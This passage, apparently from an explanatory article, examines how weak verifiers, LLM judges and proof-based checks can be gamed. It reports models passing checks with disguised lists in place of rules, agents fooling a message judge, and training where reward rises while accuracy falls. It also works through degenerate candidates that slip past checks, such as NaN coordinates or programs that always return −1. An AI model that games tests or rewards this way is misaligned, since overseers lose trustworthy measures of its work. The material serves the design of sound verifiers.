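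Froger and colleagues added the same message-style check to every task, and it stopped this exploit in follow-up experiments, though they give no figures. A style check can recognise a message that no person would send, but an agent could still write a fluent message with the wrong name, which the judge would have to catch by comparing the message with the reference.

Giving the judge less to decide also helps. In a set of 450 hand-labelled runs, 53% of those that a language model passed on its own were real successes, compared with 99% of those that the combined verifier passed. Those runs came from agents doing the benchmark's tasks, so the 99% doesn't show how reliable the verifier would be with an agent trained to fool it.

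### Is a list a legitimate answer?

The list of trains does separate the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, and if the instructions don't forbid a list, the model has arguably done its job. A list can even be the better answer, for example for a signalman who only ever deals with the same four trains and doesn't need a rule.

The SLR-Bench prompt is stricter than this defence assumes. The example shown by Helff and colleagues asks for "a prolog rule of the form 'eastbound(Train) :- Body.'" and says to aim for the shortest correct one. A plain list of trains doesn't have that form, but the disguised list does, and it uses only terms that the prompt defines. It falls short only on length, which the prompt treats as an aim, not a requirement. A model that can't find the real rule could reasonably offer the disguised list as a last resort, though it would be more helpful to admit that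 it hadn't found the rule.

Helff and colleagues suggest that disguised lists may reflect pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt demands a rule and a disguised list is the easiest thing to write in that form. The outputs alone can't show which explanation is right, but the verifier needs fixing in either case.

Being unable to solve the puzzles doesn't by itself explain why models give lists. GPT-4o solved 1% of the hardest puzzles and gave no lists, while GPT-5 Nano solved 3% and gave 184. Difficulty seems to matter mainly for models that already tend to give lists, since these models give them mostly on puzzles where finding a rule is hard.

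The puzzle study didn't vary the instructions, so it can't show whether an explicit ban on lists would have worked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* has some evidence from coding problems with deliberately exploitable verifiers. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, Qwen models became significantly better at finding new ones only when the prompt told them to look. GPT-OSS models improved with or without that instruction. How much a prompt's wording restrains a model may therefore depend on the model family.

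The evidence about incentives is stronger, because the two OLMo runs used the same model and puzzles and differed only in what earned a reward. But a weak verifier doesn't always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that when small models trained on a coding benchmark's ordinary weak tests, the share of wrong programs earning rewards did not grow over 400 steps, perhaps because those programs had many unrelated bugs and offered no single trick to learn.

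## Room and poster layouts: combining many imperfect checks

A train puzzle has one hidden rule, but a request for a room or poster has many requirements, some of which the user may not think to mention. It is hard to write one program that tests them all. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.4 write 50 imperfect checks for each request, then combined the results. They tried this on 13 descriptions of rooms and 13 of posters and book covers.

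### A music room with all the right furniture

One description asks for a music practice room with a piano in a corner and a semicircle of chairs and music stands for a string quartet. A simple check could count one piano, four chairs and four stands, but a room can pass it and still be useless, for example because the stands overlap the chairs or face away from them.

A check for overlaps has a different weakness. *iARCS* (2026), which trains a generator of 3D rooms, includes a reward of +1 when no objects on the floor overlap. An empty room would also get the +1, so this reward is useful only alongside rewards for including furniture.

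GPT-5.4 built its checks from geometric queries, such as the distance between two objects, whether one faces the other and whether they overlap. One published check for the music room pairs each chair with a stand and tests that the two face each other. It also tests whether the chairs form a semicircle around the average position of the stands. Measured from that point, the chairs must span an angle of between 57 and 203 degrees, and the farthest chair can be at most 1.8 times as far away as the nearest.

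A straight row of chairs passes this test, although the test should reject one according to its description. Suppose the chairs and stands are each half a metre across, the chairs are in a line with their centres 1 metre apart, and each stand is 1 metre in front of its chair. The chairs then span 113 degrees, and the outer ones are 1.6 times as far away as the inner ones. The layout also meets the other conditions, as long as the piano is in its corner. Trying obvious layouts like this one is an easy way to find such gaps, as a later section explains.

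### Four stages and four ways to combine votes

A generator first produces 100 layouts from the description. The user then labels about ten of them as good or bad and can add notes, such as "the piano is not in the corner". The labelled set must include at least one good and one bad layout. Only 14% of the music rooms were good, so ten random ones would all be bad about 22% of the time, and the user would then have to label more.

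In the third stage, GPT-5.4 reads the description, the labelled layouts and the notes, and writes the 50 checks. It writes a separate plan for each check before writing the code, which encourages the checks to differ. Each check votes yes or no on a layout, or abstains.

The last stage combines the votes. Zhang and colleagues compared four methods:

- *Majority* gives every check equal weight and accepts a layout if most of the checks that don't abstain vote yes.
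- *Logistic regression* fits a weight for each check to the labelled layouts.
- *Top-1* uses only the check that did best on the labelled layouts.
- *Weaver* estimates how reliable each check is from its votes on all the layouts, including the unlabelled ones.

Ten labels are too few to determine 50 weights, because many different sets of weights will fit them equally well. Top-1 has a similar problem, since several checks may get all ten layouts right, and it then picks one of those checks at random.

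### How Weaver estimates reliability

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, introduced Weaver for choosing between language models' answers to questions. Let π be the share of candidates that are good, and suppose check i accepts a share a_i of the good ones and b_i of the bad ones. Weaver assumes that the checks' errors are independent once it is known whether a candidate is good. Two checks, i and j, then both accept a candidate with probability

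π × a_i × a_j + (1 − π) × b_i × b_j.

The votes show how often both checks in each pair accept, and the labelled examples give an estimate of π. Weaver looks for the values of a and b that best match the observed rates for every check and every pair. It then scores a candidate by Bayes' rule. Each yes from check i multiplies the odds that the candidate is good by a_i/b_i, and each no multiplies them by (1 − a_i)/(1 − b_i).

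This works because accurate checks agree with one another more often than chance. The excess in how often two checks both accept is

π(1 − π)(a_i − b_i)(a_j − b_j).

For example, suppose 20% of candidates are good, and two checks each accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Each check accepts 34% of all candidates. If their votes were unrelated, they would both accept 11.6%, but they actually both accept 19.4%.

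A check that accepts everything has a = b = 1. Its excess agreement with every other check is zero, and its yes vote leaves the odds unchanged, so it carries no information. A check that rejects everything also carries no information. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed any check that gave the same vote, or abstained, on more than 95% of the layouts. A much lower limit could remove good checks, because a perfect check for the music room would reject 86% of the layouts.

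This filter wasn't enough, and Weaver still failed on the layouts. Most of the labelled examples were bad, so GPT-5.4 tended to write checks that were too strict and rejected many good layouts. Such a check can still accept more than 5% of layouts and stay in. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a stronger filter that uses the labels. It keeps a check only if it meets at least one of three conditions on the labelled layouts:

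- At least 75% of the layouts it accepts are good (its *precision*).
- At least 75% of the layouts it rejects are bad.
- Its *F1 score* is at least 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and *recall*, the share of good layouts that the check accepts.

The condition on rejected layouts is easy to meet when most layouts are bad. If nine of the ten labelled layouts are bad, a check that rejects all ten meets the condition, so the 95% filter is still necessary.

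Agreement alone can't show whether the checks are better or worse than chance, because the formula for excess agreement gives the same result whether every check is better than chance or worse by the same amount. Weaver therefore has to assume that most checks are better than chance. Removing those that do badly on the labelled layouts makes this assumption safer.

### Independent errors and shared blind spots

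Suppose five checks each wrongly accept 20% of bad layouts. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them accept the same bad layout is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

or about 6%. If all five share one blind spot and accept the same bad layouts, the majority still accepts 20%.

Real checks probably share some of their errors. Suppose all five checks wrongly accept the same 10% of bad layouts, and their other errors are independent. A majority vote then accepts about 11% of bad layouts. Adding more checks that accept the same 10% cannot bring this rate below 10%.

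Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that their checks often made the same mistakes, though they didn't measure this. In a task about an arcade room, the average check accepted 74% of the good layouts. If 50 such checks erred independently, a majority would accept more than 99.9% of good layouts and almost no bad ones. The actual majority accepted 80% of the good layouts, and 17% of the layouts it accepted were bad, compared with 16% for the average check.

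Language models used as judges have the same problem, even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is r, then n judges are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

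independent votes. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

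Shared errors can also distort Weaver's estimates. Suppose the two checks in the earlier example wrongly accept the same 20% of bad candidates. Then 32.2% of all candidates pass both checks. If the errors were independent, that much agreement would require a gap a − b of about 1.14 for each check, but even a perfect check has a gap of only 1. Weaver would therefore overrate both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Weaver did well partly because their checks overlapped in what they tested, but overlapping checks may agree because they make the same mistakes.

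Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If every member overrates a candidate by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of a candidate that really is that much better. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as the user's labels. Ten labels can reveal a common blind spot but will often miss a rare one. If a blind spot affects 5% of layouts, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten labeled layouts will show it.

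### Results against language-model judges

To test the combined checks, Zhang and colleagues had a person label all 100 layouts for every task. They compared the programs with four language models that judged each layout directly, either from its data or from an image. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Layouts | Source of the votes | Majority | Logistic regression | Top-1 | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
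| Rooms | Programs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | Judges, from data | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Rooms | Judges, from images | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Posters | Programs | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Posters | Judges, from data | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Posters | Judges, from images | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

With the best method for each, the programs had an F1 of 0.84 on rooms and 0.79 on posters, compared with 0.49 and 0.59 for the judges. The headline claim that the programs' F1 was up to seven times that of the judges compares the two logistic regression scores for rooms, 0.77 and 0.11. The 0.11 is a very weak baseline, since a verifier that accepted every room would average 0.41.

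Even that comparison gives the programs an advantage. GPT-5.4 wrote all of them, while three of the four judges were small open models. GPT-5.4 also had the labelled layouts and the user's notes, but the judges had only the description and the layout. The results support the whole method over asking these judges, but they don't show how much of the gain came from using programs.

Weaver had or tied for the best F1 on 18 of the 26 tasks. It helped most where the checks were too strict. For the cover of an architecture book, majority vote accepted only 3% of the good layouts and had an F1 of 0.06, compared with 0.93 for Weaver.

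However, F1 weights false acceptances and false rejections similarly, although false acceptances usually harm a search more. On posters, 94% of the layouts that the majority vote accepted were good, compared with 85% of those Weaver accepted. Where new layouts are easy to generate, the majority vote could be the safer choice despite its lower F1.

### Steering a generator with the checks

Zhang and colleagues also used the Weaver verifier to guide a room generator. After each rejection, the generator tried again, up to ten layouts in total. In one version, the only feedback was that the layout had failed. In another, the generator also received messages from the checks the layout had failed, with the most reliable first. A third version used feedback from GPT-5.4, which was given an image of the room.

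A human evaluator then judged 25 finished layouts per task. The table shows the share the evaluator approved. The last column gives Weaver's precision on the original layouts, before any steering.

| Room | No feedback | GPT-5.4 as judge | Weaver, pass or fail only | Weaver, with messages | Precision before steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 18% | 28% | 40% | 96% | 97% |
| Music room | 14% | 12% | 64% | 100% | 67% |
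| Dining room | 30% | 60% | 84% | 84% | 61% |
| College dorm | 21% | 56% | 40% | 84% | 92% |
| Hotel lobby | 34% | 48% | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| Average | 23.4% | 40.8% | 65.6% | 89.6% | 79% |

The detailed messages helped the generator make better rooms, and the approval rate almost quadrupled, from 23.4% to 89.6%. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 66.2% improvement, which is the difference in percentage points.

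Approval with messages was higher on average than the earlier precision, but this doesn't show that the verifier stayed as accurate, because precision rises automatically when the generator makes a larger share of good layouts. In the music room task, the original figures imply that the verifier accepted 84% of good layouts and about 7% of bad ones. If steering made half of all the layouts good, about 93% of those accepted would be good with no change in the verifier. Even if the verifier began to accept 20% of bad layouts, 81% of those accepted would be good, still above the original 67%. Measuring the change would require labeling the steered layouts that the verifier rejected as well as those it accepted, which Zhang and colleagues don't report doing.

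The approval rates may also include layouts that the verifier never accepted. With pass-or-fail feedback, the hotel lobby runs used an average of 10.0 attempts, so every run reached the limit. The evaluator approved all 25 final lobbies, which suggests the verifier was rejecting good ones.

The feedback also had few chances to steer the generator, which needed an average of only 2.2 attempts per layout with detailed messages. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much the average score of several evaluators can overstate the quality of the winning candidate, assuming that very large errors are rare. The part of the limit due to search grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it doubles between 10 candidates and 10,000. The limit applies to a search that learns from earlier scores only if very large errors stay as rare as before. Detailed feedback makes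 that less certain, because the generator learns which checks it failed.

Training applies much more pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems received the average verdict of four models, including itself, as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect this when evaluators share a bias. Averaging more of them makes training converge on the outputs that the biased average scores highest. Without a shared bias, averaging reduces reward hacking.

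### AutoPyVerifier: searching for a small set of checks

Fifty programs and their weights are hard for a person to inspect. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instead searches for a set of one to six Python checks that together predict whether a language model's response is correct. The paper tests this approach on mathematics, programming, instruction following and function calling, in which a model has to use outside tools.

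A language model writes several starting sets of checks, and the search then runs 20 rounds of revision. In each round, a model acting as a critic is shown examples that the current set wrongly accepted or rejected, and it identifies the loopholes and overly strict rules. Another call to the model then writes up to three revised sets. The search favours sets with a high F1, few checks and few revisions so far.

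By default, a response must pass every check in a set. If five checks each accepted 20% of wrong responses and their errors were independent, together they would accept only 0.03% of wrong responses. But if each check also rejected 10% of correct responses, only 59% of those would pass all five. If all five checks accepted the same wrong responses, the set would still accept 20% of wrong responses.

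The search also gives a bonus to sets that pass more than half of the correct responses and fail more than half of the wrong ones, so a set that passes or fails everything can't earn it. The bonus affects only which set the search revises next. The final choice depends on F1 and size.

Some of the starting sets probably rejected every response. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the model being checked was right 22 times. If the reported F1 is an average of the scores for right and wrong responses, rejecting all 60 would score 38.8 out of 100. Three of the five models that wrote checks started at exactly that score.

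The largest improvement was 55.0 points, from 30.1 to 85.1, for function-calling checks written by GPT-5.4. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured it on the same labelled responses that had guided the search. On another model's responses, the starting and final sets of checks both scored 49.7. Checks written by Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same task did improve on the other model's responses, from 23.7 to 74.3.

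They also gave the best checks to GPT-4.1 as tools for testing its drafts. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 to 17.0 points on all four benchmarks, so the checks were still useful when a model revised its work in response to them. The same benchmarks had supplied the labelled responses.

The best set for AIME shows why it is worth reading the checks. One check compares the response's answer with a field called "reference_answer". A language model fills in such fields from the problem and the response, so this one may contain only that model's own attempt. Another check rejects any response that uses the word "try" 12 times or more. Repeating the word may be a sign that a model is struggling, but a model trained against this check could pass it by using a different word.

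## Testing and redesigning a check before the search uses it

Running a check on a few deliberately bad candidates takes minutes and can expose faults that nobody noticed in the code. A careful reader might spot that counting the word "try" is a poor way to judge a solution, but the fault in the symmetry check for packing is easy to miss until someone runs the check on a grid.

### Trying trivial candidates first

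Before the search starts, whoever writes a check can write down the lowest-effort candidates they can think of and run the check on each. Four kinds of candidate cover many of the degenerate solutions in the earlier cases.

| Kind | Sorting program | GPU kernel | Packing of 26 circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | returns an empty list | writes nothing to its output | a list with no circles |
| Constant | returns 1, 2, 3 for every input | returns zeros | 26 equal circles |
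| Collapsed | repeats the smallest number | copies the first row's answer to every row | 26 circles of radius 0 at one point |
| Naive | returns its input unchanged | returns its input unchanged | a 5×5 grid with one more circle in a gap |

If any of these candidates passes, the author rejects or rewrites the check, then runs the whole list again. A repair aimed at one candidate may not stop another. For example, requiring a sorting program's output to be as long as its input rules out the empty list, but a program that repeats the smallest number to the required length still passes because a list of equal numbers counts as sorted.

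This rule applies to checks that earn a candidate credit. Trivial candidates may harmlessly pass checks that only determine whether a candidate is eligible for scoring. For example, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests packings with a function from AlphaEvolve's validation script that checks for overlapping circles and circles outside the square. An empty list has neither, so it should pass. This is harmless while the score is the sum of the radii, because an empty list scores zero, but a search shouldn't award a subgoal point for "no overlaps".

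The tests should also include malformed candidates. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a less-than or greater-than comparison with "not a number" (NaN) is always false. Suppose a check rejects a circle when x − r < 0 or x + r > 1, and rejects a pair of circles when they are too close. If every centre is NaN, none of these conditions is true, so the layout passes with radii of any size. The check's author can prevent this by accepting a circle only when x − r ≥ 0 and x + r ≤ 1, and a pair only when the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii.

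The list also needs some known good solutions, which should pass. Otherwise a check that rejects everything would look perfect.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of progress only if candidates that have made progress pass more often than trivial ones. The ratio to estimate is

R = P(pass | real progress) / P(pass | naive baseline).

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of real progress by R. Suppose one packing in ten is better than the grid and the other nine are versions of the grid, so the odds are 1 to 9. If R is 4, a pass raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance that the packing is better than the grid.

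If the grid always passes, the denominator is 1. The numerator is a probability, so R can't be more than 1. Passing is then no evidence of progress and may be evidence against it. If only half of the better packings pass, R is 0.5, and a pass lowers the chance of real progress from 10% to about 5%.

The author can estimate the numerator of R from good candidates that earlier searches found, and the denominator from variants of the baseline. In the packing example, the extra circle can go in any of the grid's 16 gaps, and the radii sum to 2.5414 in every case. Eight of these layouts are symmetric about a diagonal, and four of those eight also have their average centre within 0.01 of the middle. The two checks from the earlier example therefore pass 25% of the variants, so R could be as high as 4.

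That figure is too optimistic because the search needs to find only one of the four. Counting the baseline as passing if any easy variant passes is safer, and brings R back to 1 at most. Even if 100 random variants all fail, the true pass rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and a search may be good at finding that 3%. A short search that optimises for the check alone is a harder test. Any degenerate solution it returns goes on the list of trivial candidates.

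### Redesigning the packing checks

The grid also passes the check "every circle has at least four contacts", which sounds like a better subgoal than symmetry because a loose circle probably wastes space. If walls count as contacts, each corner circle touches two walls and two neighbours, each edge circle touches one wall and three neighbours, each inner circle touches at least four neighbours, and the extra circle touches four.

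The check may also reject the packings it is meant to find, because a small circle in the gap between three larger ones has exactly three contacts. Lowering the requirement to three would fix that, since every circle in a best possible packing has at least three contacts. A circle with only two could move aside and grow. The grid would still pass the lower requirement.

The grid would also pass a more sophisticated check, one requiring that no other radii for the same centres have a larger sum. Standard software can find the largest sum once the centres are fixed. The extra circle and one of the four around it have radii that add up to at most 0.1414, the distance between their centres. The other 24 circles can be split into 12 neighbouring pairs, and the radii in each pair add up to at most 0.2. So the sum can't exceed 0.1414 + 12 × 0.2 = 2.5414, which the grid already reaches.

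Requiring all the radii to differ rejects the grid but still accepts a nearly identical layout, in which the radii of the 25 large circles are reduced by one billionth, two billionths and so on up to 25 billionths. This lowers the sum of the radii by only 0.0000003. The altered layout also passes the four-contact check if that check allows rounding errors of up to one millionth, so combining the two checks doesn't help.

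Raising the minimum difference to 0.001 makes the check worse. The check then passes a grid with radii of 0.1, 0.099 and so on down to 0.076, with a sum of only 2.24, and rejects a good packing if two of its circles are equal.

A more reliable approach is to measure how far a packing improves on the baseline:

score = (sum − 2.5414) / (2.635 − 2.5414).

Values below 0 count as 0, values above 1 count as 1, and an invalid packing gets 0.

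| Packing | Sum of radii | Four contacts | All radii differ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid plus one circle | 2.5414 | pass | fail | 0 |
| The same, shrunk by billionths | 2.5414 | pass | pass | 0 |
| The same, with radii 0.001 apart | 2.24 | fail | pass | 0 |
| Irregular packing | 2.60 | depends on the layout | depends on the layout | 0.63 |

No trivial candidate on the list earns credit, because credit requires a valid packing that beats the grid. *Escher-Loop* (2026) instead normalises the sum with a reference value of 2.6350. Dividing by that value, as in the earlier BES example, gives the grid and the irregular packing scores that differ by only about 0.02.

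*EvoDuet* (2026) reports a packing with a sum of 2.635983, so a search for a record should raise or remove the new scale's upper limit. At the lower end, every packing worse than the grid scores 0. At least one of ShinkaEvolve's three GPT-5 runs ended below 2.5414, and this score would not have distinguished that run's better programs from its worse ones. Starting the search from the grid, or allowing negative scores, avoids the problem.

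### Why a safe score gives little guidance

Between its lower and upper limits, the new score ranks packings exactly as the sum does. It widens the differences between them, which makes a search such as BES favour the better packings more strongly, but it provides no information about how to improve any of them. It also doesn't offset bad subgoals. If BES used it as the root score and kept the symmetry and centroid checks, the grid would score 0.70 and the irregular packing 0.54.

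A check adds guidance only if it sometimes ranks a packing above one with a larger sum. This helps if the favoured packing leads to better ones and hurts if it is a dead end like the grid. Tests can show which happens more often among known candidates, but not among those the search will find later.

One partial solution is to run a fixed optimiser on each layout and score the result. The program in *EvoDuet* does something similar internally. It starts from layouts with six staggered rows, finds the best radii for the given centres, then adjusts centres and radii together. With this kind of score, a rough layout with a sum of 2.3 could beat the grid if the optimiser turned it into a packing with a sum of 2.60. The score would count only real packings, but each candidate would take longer to score, and layouts that suit the chosen optimiser would have an advantage.

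Rejecting every imperfect check can also hurt performance. The revised version of *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* tests the search on the knights-and-knaves puzzles without subgoals. Performance fell to about the level of a standard training method, or below it, so the search evidently needed the subgoal checks even though they were loose.

The harm from false rejections depends on whether they are random. If a final verifier rejects 60% of correct solutions at random, the search needs about 2.5 times as many samples to have one accepted. If it rejects every packing with two equal circles, and all the best packings have two equal circles, the search can't get a best packing accepted however many samples it draws. The known good solutions used to test a check should therefore be as different from one another as possible.

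### Altering a correct solution

One way to test a check is to run it on trivial candidates. Another, which programmers call *mutation testing*, is to damage a correct solution slightly and see whether the damaged version still passes.

In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu look for gaps in the specifications of formally verified programs. A *specification* states precisely what a program must do, and verification software tries to prove that the program meets it on every input. In their introductory example, a program adds 1 to every number in a list. The specification requires each number in the result to be 1 more than the corresponding number in the input. If the program also deletes the last number, the proof still succeeds because every remaining number is correct. The specification must also require the two lists to have the same length.

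Some of these gaps are intentional. A specification for sorting should allow any sorting method, so a program that switches from one method to another should still meet it. Ji and Xu's tool, FAST, uses the program's ordinary tests to help identify which gaps are intentional. If an altered program meets the specification but fails a test, the specification probably omits something its author wanted. If the altered program also passes the tests, and they cover the altered code, the gap is probably intentional. If the tests don't cover that code, a person has to decide.

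Ji and Xu first tried FAST on the Diem Payment Network, software for a digital currency. FAST found 404 places to make changes, and 16 altered programs still met the specification. They confirmed that 13 of these revealed real omissions in the specification. One change stopped an account's sequence number from increasing after a transaction, which could let an attacker submit the same transaction again.

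The second program, Amazon's S2N, encrypts internet connections and has 6,772 places to change. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so FAST ran an evolutionary search for altered programs that caused fewer verification errors. The aim was to find incorrect programs that satisfy the verifier. After 72 hours, FAST had found 348 altered programs that satisfied it. Ji and Xu examined 22 and confirmed that 21 revealed blind spots, but they had given priority to programs that failed tests, so the proportion among all 348 may be lower.

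In one case, two changes each failed verification alone, but together they passed and disabled a safety condition. Testing the changes one at a time would have missed this. Mutation testing also mostly finds gaps that small changes to the original program can reveal. A list of eastbound trains differs from a rule by more than a small change, so someone testing the train puzzles would still need to try the list itself.

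### Giving the search a counterexample

A check can also guide a search without awarding partial credit, by reporting exactly where a candidate failed. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) applied this to planning problems, such as moving blocks between stacks into a given arrangement. A language model wrote a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how far each arrangement is from the goal. A simple method called hill climbing then repeatedly moved to an arrangement with a lower estimate.

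Hill climbing gets stuck if no available move lowers the estimate, so Pereira and colleagues required every arrangement it could reach on the way to the goal to have a move that does. When the checker found an arrangement without such a move, it stopped and gave the model that arrangement, its estimate, and the estimate after each possible move.

In one example, block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. The first heuristic estimated 4 for the starting position but 5 after lifting either block, so hill climbing couldn't begin. The final heuristic detected in the starting position that the two blocks were in each other's way. It estimated 6 for that position and 5 after lifting a block, so the first move counted as progress.

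Trivial heuristics fail this check. For example, no move can lower the value of a heuristic that returns 0 everywhere. If a heuristic fully passes on a solvable problem, hill climbing with it is certain to reach the goal, so passing requires solving the problem.

The model needed an average of 3.4 programs for each type of planning problem, compared with a fixed 25 for the best earlier method. The new heuristics solved an average of 623.3 of 900 larger test problems with hill climbing, while the earlier method solved 573 with a more thorough search that can backtrack.

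Pereira and colleagues also tried telling the model only which training problem its heuristic had failed to solve and how much searching it had done. The resulting heuristics solved 412.3 problems with hill climbing and 572.7 with the more thorough search. The model was now writing heuristics for the more thorough search, so both the feedback and the goal had changed, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the counterexamples alone.

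The checker tested the property only on small training problems, with a limit of 30 seconds each, and counted a timeout as a pass. Only one of 2,700 test runs reached an arrangement from which no move lowered the estimate, but about 830 hit the time limit, and some of those might have reached one later.

The same idea could work for packing. The verifier could report a candidate's largest empty gap and its loosest circles instead of awarding points for symmetry. The model could use this information to improve the packing, but the score would still be the sum of the radii.

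### Why a proof can still be worthless

Tests can cover only some inputs. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to argue that coding benchmarks should require a proof of correctness, which covers every input.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not solve the problem if the specification is too weak. Binary search should find a number in a sorted list and return its position, or −1 if the number is missing. Suppose the specification requires only that the answer be at least −1 and less than the length of the list. A program that always returns −1 can be proved to meet this specification on every input, but it never finds a number.

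*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) checks for gaps in a specification by requiring two proofs. The first shows that the program meets the specification. The second shows that the specification allows no result except the program's. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, a weak specification might require only that the result be at least a. If a is 1 and b is 5, this allows 3, but the program returns 5, so the second proof fails.

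Zeng and colleagues applied this test to three existing collections of verified programs, and only 76%, 61% and 43% of the examples passed. Some of the failures may be false rejections. For example, if a sorted list contains the same number twice, a good specification for binary search could allow the position of either copy. The program returns only one, so the second proof would fail even though both the program and the specification are correct.

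The two-way proof also has a loophole if one model writes both the program and the specification. A program that always returns −1 exactly matches the specification "the result is −1". Given four attempts at each of a set of new problems, GPT-5 produced a matching program and specification for 2.65% of them, the highest rate of the three models in the main comparison. Many of these programs solved a simpler problem than the one requested.

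One example task was to count the ways of arranging players in a tournament. The program returned 2^(n−1) for n players, the number of possible sets of match results in a fixed tournament. The specification described that formula accurately, so it matched the program.

In a separate step, Zeng and colleagues had one language model translate the specification back into English and another compare the translation with the original request. In the tournament example, the second model gave a suitably low score of 5 out of 100, but its published explanation is about the revenues of a ski resort. The paper may have printed the wrong explanation, or the model may have compared the wrong texts. Either way, the second model has the same weaknesses as any other language-model judge.

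A verifier that requires proofs can also reject many correct programs. Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 189 tasks, and 142 of its programs passed the tests. With up to 50 attempts at a proof, the model proved only 29 of them correct. It then made up to 50 attempts to prove each of the other 113 wrong, and never succeeded. Many of those 113 were probably correct, but the verifier would have rejected all of them. Newer models can probably prove more of them.

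### What no redesign can guarantee

The methods above look for candidates that a check scores wrongly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward can be safe however the search proceeds. (The paper also appeared with "Reward Gaming" in its title.) For each policy π, let J_true(π) be its average total under the true reward and J_proxy(π) its average total under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π' with

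J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π') and J_true(π) > J_true(π').

Switching from π to π' then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no two policies do this, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackable and unhackable proxies with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable. Skipping the kitchen loses at most 1 point of true reward, and each extra proxy point adds 1, so a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true reward.

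This changes if the robot can also choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, which earns an average of 0.9 under the proxy reward and 1.9 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

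The main theorem shows that if the set contains every policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. Potential-based shaping is safe because it preserves the true reward's ranking.

The argument is simplest if a policy can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every total in between. For any policy π, one mixture matches its true total and one matches its proxy total. If these mixtures were different, a mixture halfway between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which would make the proxy hackable. So the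 two mixtures are the same for every π, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove the result without the coin toss.

The theorem still applies when the search is restricted to all policies whose total reward is within a small distance of the best, or to all policies that are almost free of randomness. The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all those with no randomness. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, describes this result as unlikely to be much use in practice, because such a proxy can be almost the same as the true reward.

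Even an unhackable proxy can accept degenerate solutions, because the definition allows it to give equal scores to solutions with different true values. Suppose a search chooses between a working sorting program, one that always returns an empty list, and one that crashes. The verifier scores them 1, 1 and 0, and their true values are 1, 0 and 0. No switch between these three programs raises the verifier's score and lowers the true value, so the verifier is unhackable. But a search that stops at the first program to pass may choose the one that returns an empty list.

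The same verifier is hackable when policies are random. A policy that writes the working program half the time and the crashing one half the time averages 0.5 on both the verifier's score and the true value. If training turns it into a policy that always writes a program returning an empty list, the verifier's score rises to 1 while the true value falls to 0.

The theorem means that adding conditions to a proxy can't make it safe for every possible policy unless the resulting proxy ranks them all correctly. It doesn't show that a search will find the bad policies, or how much harm they would do. As Skalse and colleagues write, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a tiny disagreement as much as a disastrous one. It also counts disagreements that are unlikely to matter, such as one that arises only because a dishwashing robot could earn a very high true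 reward by solving climate change instead.

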